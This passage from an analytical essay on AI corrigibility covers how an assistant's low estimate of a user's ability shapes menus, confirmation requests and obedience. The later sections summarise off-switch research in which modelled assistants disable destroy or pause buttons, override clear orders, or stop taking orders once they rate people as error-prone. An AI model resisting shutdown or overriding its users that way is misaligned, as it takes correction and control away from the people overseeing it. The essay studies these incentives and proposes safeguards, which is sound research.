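Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez build this kind of testing into the search for the best list length, but their elimination algorithm never brings back a setting it has dropped, so it would miss a novice's improvement. They also tried UCB1, an algorithm that always chooses the setting with the highest plausible accuracy. A setting with few trials has a wide range of plausible values, so UCB1 soon tries it. This is nearly the reverse of the worst-case rule, which scores a menu by the lowest value in its range. With the monotonicity assumption added, UCB1 lost less accuracy during the search than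 the elimination algorithm did, although the researchers have no proof that it always will. Both algorithms need the right answer after each choice, and the researchers note that in some applications it is available only while the system is being designed.

Control engineers have a more deliberate version, which Feldbaum named dual control around 1960. The controller counts the information an action will provide as part of the action's value. In the example with ζ = 10 and even odds, a planner that considers only the next menu never shows a second option, because doing so loses 0.05 bits on average. A planner that looks further ahead would compare that loss with the benefit of learning who the user is. Showing two options on forty-one menus would lose about 1.9 bits in total. Knowing who the user is would then gain about 0.66 bits per menu, which would make up the loss within roughly three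 more menus.

These averages don't show how the results differ between users. During the test, the skilled user gains 0.74 bits on each menu and the novice loses 0.83, and only the skilled user benefits later. An assistant that serves one person can't offset one user's loss with another's gain, and if this user is a novice, the test only results in a loss. Exact dual control is also hard to compute for anything much larger than this example.

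### Restrictions that expire

A designer can instead make restrictions lapse unless new evidence supports them. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe a forgetting factor that can do this in therapy robots. When the factor is below 1, the robot keeps reducing its help until the patient makes errors again, whereas a factor of 1 holds the help constant as long as the patient makes no errors.

The restriction itself has to expire, as well as the belief behind it. Some motion-prediction systems move their odds back towards even between observations. Doing the same in the example with ζ = 10 would not lift the restriction on the skilled user, because that assistant shows only one item when its odds are even.

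A simple rule of this kind needs no estimate of β. The assistant makes the menu 10% longer after each correct choice and shortens it by the same factor after each mistake. The length then settles around the point where the person is right half the time, which is e^β + 1 options by the menu formula. That is about 8 for the novice and 56 for the skilled user, close to the best lengths when ζ = 2. For larger values of ζ, one mistake should undo ζ − 1 successes, so with ζ = 10 it should undo nine. The rule can't get stuck at one item, because a person always succeeds there and the menu grows. Psychologists use similar staircase procedures to find the faintest sound someone can hear.

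The rule depends on noticing mistakes that people leave in place. It also keeps testing people whose ability won't improve, such as someone with a permanent tremor, and they may find the repeated failures discouraging. A designer could test them less often, but the rule would then respond more slowly if the original estimate was wrong.

Therapy robots also use the opposite starting point. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* describes an approach in which the robot helps only when performance falls below an acceptable level. An assistant using this approach would start with 54 options and shorten the menu when the user made mistakes. A novice would lose about 13 bits over the 9 choices the assistant needs to identify them as a novice. A skilled user who started with 6 options would lose about 17 bits over 12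 choices. Starting with the long menu is therefore slightly better in this example, but not where a wrong choice can delete a file or send money.

### Requests and audits

A button marked "more options" lets a person show skill with commands that the short menu leaves out. It barely inconveniences a novice, who can ignore it. Pressing the button is only moderate evidence of skill, because a novice may press it after failing to recognise the right command on the short list. The assistant should treat an unused button as even weaker evidence that the menu was long enough, because people can't ask for a function they don't know exists, and someone who has seen only 6 commands may believe the program has no others.

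Auditors need to look for unused ability as well as mistakes. If an auditor moves the skilled user from 6 options to 54, the user's power rises from 2.33 bits to 3.80, or from about 5 effectively attainable goals to about 14. Errors also rise, from 8 in a hundred choices to 49, so an auditor who counted only errors would conclude that lifting the restriction had been a failure.

To see the second figure, the auditor has to give some randomly chosen people a longer menu than the assistant recommends. A small sample can be enough. If seven people, or one person on seven occasions, choose from 18 options and the pass mark is four correct choices out of seven, 94% of skilled users and 13% of novices pass. Raising the pass mark to five reduces the novices' pass rate to 3%, but about a fifth of skilled users then fail. The auditor should also ask people whether they wanted something the menu left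 out, and record how often they did.

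## How a low estimate of ability affects obedience and correction

In the menu example, an assistant that underrates someone only withholds options. An assistant that takes orders can also question an order, override it or act without waiting for one, and it has more reason to do any of these if it thinks the person often makes mistakes. It also has less reason to let the person stop it if it distrusts their judgement. A low estimate of ability can therefore make the assistant bolder, even though it may seem like the cautious choice.

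### Asking for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham work out how often an assistant should ask a person to confirm an order. The person wants one of two tasks, and at each request names the wrong one with probability ε. The assistant commits in advance to a number k, and carries out a task once the person has named it k times in one round, as an order followed by k − 1 confirmations. If the answers in a round differ, the person starts again. The chance that they get the task they want, discounted for delay, is

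C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k [1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k]).

The numerator covers a round in which every answer is right, and the square brackets contain the chance of a round with mixed answers. With two possible goals and ζ = 2, the person's effective power is 1 + 2 log2 C.

| Person's error rate | One order | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 bits | 0.94 bits | 0.91 bits |
| 10% | 0.67 bits | 0.89 bits | 0.88 bits |
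| 30% | −0.06 bits | 0.41 bits | 0.55 bits |
| 50% | −1.03 bits | −1.11 bits | −1.33 bits |

*Arithmetic from Heitzig and Potham's formula with γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2.*

At an error rate of 1%, obeying the first order is best by a very small margin. At 10%, the case that Heitzig and Potham report, the assistant should ask once for confirmation, and at 30% it should ask twice. (The formula in their 2025 paper gives three orders at 10%, because it leaves out the delay in the final round.)

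If the assistant plans for a 30% error rate but the user errs only 1% of the time, the user gives about 309 answers instead of 100 to complete 100 tasks, and avoids about one mistake. Under the formula, this loss is only 0.03 bits. In the opposite case, where the assistant obeys at once and the user errs 30% of the time, the loss is 0.61 bits. Underrating people is therefore less harmful here, because a request for confirmation takes their time but leaves both tasks available.

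How much control a person loses by having to repeat an order depends on their patience. For a careful user in a hurry, with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99, having to give three orders reduces control by 0.60 bits. An assistant using γ = 0.9 would have obeyed the first order, even if it expected the user to make errors 30% of the time.

Heitzig and Potham remark that the best number of requests can fall again at higher error rates, because people then often fail to confirm a correct order. At an error rate of 30%, going from three orders to four raises the chance of eventually getting the right task from 93% to 97%, but doubles the average number of answers from 8 to 16. At 50%, the answers contain no information about what the person wants, so further requests only cause delay and the best number is one. An assistant that obeys immediately may therefore either trust the person completely or regard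 their answers as noise.

The formula requires the assistant to take orders. If it could do one of the two tasks without asking, the person would have 0 bits of control. At an error rate of 40%, even the best number of confirmations leaves the person with −0.05 bits, so the assistant would score higher by its own measure if it stopped taking orders. As its estimate of the person's ability falls, it goes from obeying to asking for confirmation, and then to deciding for them.

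The formula also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. Someone who misunderstands what a task does will confirm the same wrong order every time, so asking again only delays carrying it out. If an order is irreversible, an assistant that values the person's future power has another reason to ask, because the person keeps the choice while the assistant waits. This could make the assistant slow to obey even a person who never makes mistakes.

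### Pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham also examine whether an assistant would leave its off switches working. In their model, a person has y bits of power while the assistant runs and x bits while it is paused or destroyed. A working pause button adds 1 bit because it lets the person choose whether the assistant runs, and a working destroy button adds another. The assistant assumes that at each step the person will pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q.

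When x and y are both large, the assistant keeps the pause button working rather than disabling both buttons if

p × γ × (y − x) < 1.

The left side is roughly the power the person loses on average by pausing the assistant, and the right side is the bit that the button adds. Heitzig and Potham simulated a case with y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, in which the person can attain about a thousand times as many goals with the assistant's help as without it. The assistant kept the pause button if p was below about 1 in 11. By their approximation, it keeps the destroy button only if q is below about 1 in 1,000, because destroying the assistant removes its help permanently. For most values, the assistant disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working.

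The 2025 version counts attainable goals instead of bits. In one example, the person has 100 effective goals with the assistant's help. If they would destroy the assistant with 1% probability at each step, the assistant never enables the destroy button. If the probability is 0.1%, the assistant enables both buttons, provided the person would keep at least about 92 of those goals without it.

A low estimate of ability makes a person more likely to lose the buttons in two ways. An assistant that expects people to press buttons by accident will assume higher values of p and q. An assistant that thinks the person can do little alone will also assume a lower x, and so overestimate how much they lose by pausing it. If it puts x at 80 bits instead of 90, the highest p it accepts falls by about half. Someone who pauses the assistant one step in 15 would then lose the button because it underestimated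 what they could do alone.

In this model, p and q do not depend on what the assistant is doing. The assistant never infers from being paused that it was doing something harmful, so the only benefit it sees in the button is the extra choice.

### The off-switch game

The missing inference is central to the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot considers an action whose value to a person may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of zero), or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If the person knows the action's value and always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the person will stop the action only if it is bad.

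A robot that treats the person's decision as a random event gains nothing by waiting. The same is true if it is certain what the person wants and thinks they might make a mistake. For a robot whose belief about the value follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

incentive to wait = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (chance of a correction),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the belief. The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action when its value rises by one unit. A correction means that the person overrules the robot's best guess, so the last term is what the robot would lose if lightning overruled it equally often. The robot therefore has more reason to wait if it is unsure of the value or if the person's decisions track the value closely.

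*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the uncertainty to two probabilities, one for whether the action is better than switching off and one for whether the person acts rationally. A similar simplification makes the effect of a low estimate easy to see. Suppose the action is worth either +1 or −1, the robot gives the good outcome a probability of g, and the person decides wrongly with probability ε. Acting at once is worth 2g − 1 on average and waiting is worth g − ε. If the robot thinks the action is probably good, it should wait only when

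ε < 1 − g,

which means that the person must be less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

A robot that is 80% sure of its action will wait for someone with an error rate of 1%, but will act without waiting for someone whose error rate it estimates at 30%. If that person's error rate is actually 1%, acting at once is worth 0.60, while waiting would have been worth 0.79. If the robot thinks the two error rates are equally likely, it averages them to 15.5% and waits. Planning for the worst case over human ability makes it assume the 30% rate and act, so it is less willing to accept correction. Doubting its own judgement, which lowers g, makes it more willing.

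Whether the robot waits for the person also depends on the size of the possible harm. A robot that is 90% sure its action is good and expects the person to err 30% of the time acts at once if the possible harm equals the possible benefit, but waits if the harm is four times as large. It can therefore remain cautious about dangerous actions without rating the person's ability highly, if it can identify which actions are dangerous.

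*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reports the same problem case, a robot that is too certain of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is easier to switch off but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about the action in another way might disable the switch first and investigate afterwards.

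### Obedience when the model is wrong

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what the person wants. The robot can disobey any order. They prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model can do better by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying. The less rational the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns from their orders.

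Whether the robot obeys depends on its estimate of β. (Both Milli and colleagues and the original off-switch paper reverse the scale, so that 0 means perfectly rational. Here, a higher β means a more reliable person.) Suppose a robot starts out 90% sure that the user prefers task B to task A, the tasks differ in value by 1, and the user orders A. If the robot thinks the user is skilled (β = 4), the order multiplies the odds in favour of A by 55, to about 6 to 1, so the robot obeys. If it thinks the user is a novice (β = 2), the order multiplies the odds by only 7.4, which leaves them slightly in favour of B, so the robot does B.

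If the user really is a novice and the robot's initial belief was sound, overriding the order is the better guess. But if the robot has mistaken a skilled user for a novice, it overrides a clear order that it should have followed, and the user has to repeat the order before the robot obeys. Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err towards a low β when learning from people therefore has a drawback for robots with strong initial beliefs, because they act on those beliefs for longer.

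Milli and colleagues show that a robot avoids this problem if it uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of preferences that best explains the person's orders, regardless of the robot's initial beliefs. A wrong β scales all the estimated preferences by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. The robot that would be optimal with a correct model doesn't have this protection, because β determines how much weight it gives an order relative to its initial beliefs. The maximum-likelihood robot also obeys the first order whenever some possible set of preferences would make that order the best choice, and no other robot that acts on an estimate of the person's preferences is more obedient at that point.

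The protection covers only an error in a single β. If someone is reliable on one screen and unreliable on another, a robot that misjudges the difference will give some orders the wrong weight and may choose a different action. Milli and colleagues also assume that mistakes follow the Boltzmann rule, but note that real people's mistakes do not.

The robot may also lack a way to represent something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots with such gaps obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

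To detect gaps in a robot's model, Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders while checking how often its own estimate from a single order would have led to the same action. If it would often have disobeyed, the robot concluded that its model was incomplete and kept obeying. This robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The check treats surprising orders as possible evidence that the robot's model is wrong, whereas a robot that adjusts only β would treat them as evidence that the person is less able. The tests used simulated people, and the method requires that obeying ten orders be safe.

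### Presuming ability and preventing harm

Lawyers and teachers also have to make assumptions about someone's ability when they have little evidence. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that a person can make their own decisions. Anyone who claims that a person lacks this capacity has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true for a particular decision at a particular time. They must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and they can't treat an unwise decision as proof of incapacity.

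An assistant that followed these principles would not apply a low β from one kind of decision to another, and it would try clearer labels or better grouping before removing options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar distinction for self-driving cars. They argue that a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler can't judge when to use it, but that this argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. An assistant with only one β could not distinguish the two passengers if both often pressed the wrong button.

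Anne Donnellan, a researcher in special education, proposed a related principle in 1984, the criterion of the least dangerous assumption. She argued that when teachers lack conclusive data about a student, they should act on the assumption that, if wrong, would do the least damage to the student's chances of living independently as an adult. Like minimax regret, this criterion compares the harm from the possible mistakes, but over a much longer period. In the menu example, clutter and restriction do nearly equal immediate harm, but an underestimate can also perpetuate itself, so the criterion favours the longer menu.

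The main objection to presuming that people are able is that most of them may not be. If nine in ten users are novices, an assistant that treats everyone as skilled until proven otherwise will clutter most people's screens. The Act deliberately sets a high bar because it governs who may take a decision away from someone. An assistant that chooses a default menu takes away much less, especially if the user can ask for more options.

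The case for protection is strongest when a mistake is irreversible or harms someone else. A person who has lost their savings or their life can't use the evidence to correct the assistant's estimate, and other people did not agree to bear the risk. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good does not justify coercing them, but that preventing harm to others can. He still allowed a bystander to pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, since the person doesn't want to fall into the river. The bystander knows more about the bridge but need not think the person less able. If the danger is uncertain, Mill thought a warning was usually enough.

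### Separate limits on irreversible actions

Heitzig and Potham's measure handles dangerous options without a special rule. Their example is a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. Without the pill, the person can attain x effective goals, and in a coma only one, which is staying alive. Having the pill adds one more possible goal, which contributes v to their total. The value of v is below 1 and is higher if the person could use the pill reliably when they wanted to. For large x, and with one setting of the parameters, the assistant provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below about

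[(1 − γ)/γ] × v/x²,

where γ is now the assistant's own discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and x = 100, the limit is less than one in a million. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant will provide the pill only if the person is sufficiently rational and very unlikely to take it.

However, the limit becomes looser as x falls. An assistant that wrongly puts x at 10 instead of 100 will accept a probability about 100 times as high, because it thinks the person has less to lose. A low estimate of ability may also make the assistant think the person is more likely to take the pill by accident, which works in the other direction, so the overall effect could be more protection or less.

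Heitzig and Potham expect the assistant to be even less willing to provide the means of harming others, though they don't analyse this case formally. They expect this because a parameter makes the assistant averse to inequality. If that parameter is set to 1 and two people each have only 1 bit of power, the assistant won't take one person's bit to benefit the other, however much the other would gain.

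A designer could instead limit the dangerous action itself. Suppose one of 54 commands permanently deletes the user's files. The table shows how often a user who wants a different command would delete them by mistake.

| | Novice (β = 2) | Skilled user (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 54 options | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 6 options, including deletion | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| 54 options, with confirmation for deletion | 0.2% | 0.02% |

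*Arithmetic from the Boltzmann rule, per choice. The confirmation screen offers "delete" and "cancel".*

If deletion stays on the menu, shortening the menu makes accidental deletion more likely, because wrong clicks are spread over fewer options. Removing deletion would prevent these accidents, but the designer could also remove it from the long menu. Asking for confirmation reduces the novice's risk to about an eighth, and the skilled user loses only about 0.001 bits, compared with 1.47 bits on the novice's menu. The program could also make deletion reversible without asking for confirmation, by keeping deleted files for a month.

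A lower estimate of ability protects better when the harm is spread over many options and the designer can't list the dangerous ones. If every wrong choice does the same small damage, only the overall error rate matters, and cutting the menu from 54 options to 6 lowers the novice's error rate from 88% to 40%. A list of dangerous commands can also miss a series of individually harmless steps that together do lasting damage. In an emergency, waiting for confirmation may cause irreversible harm. Confirmation screens catch accidents but don't stop someone who intends harm, so for weapons or poisons the designer may have to withhold the option from everyone, including people with a legitimate use for it.

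Heitzig and Potham suggest a broader limit that lets the assistant take an action only if it doesn't expect people's long-term power to fall below the present level. The assistant would calculate the present and expected levels from the same capability model, so an error in β could still allow a harmful action or block a safe one. A confirmation screen or an undo period that applies to everyone doesn't depend on β.

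The designer can likewise put the pause button outside the assistant's control, so that the assistant can't disable it when it expects people to press it too often. In the self-driving car, a parent or a remote operator could hold the switch. The toddler then couldn't stop the car by accident, and the car still wouldn't decide whether anyone may stop it.
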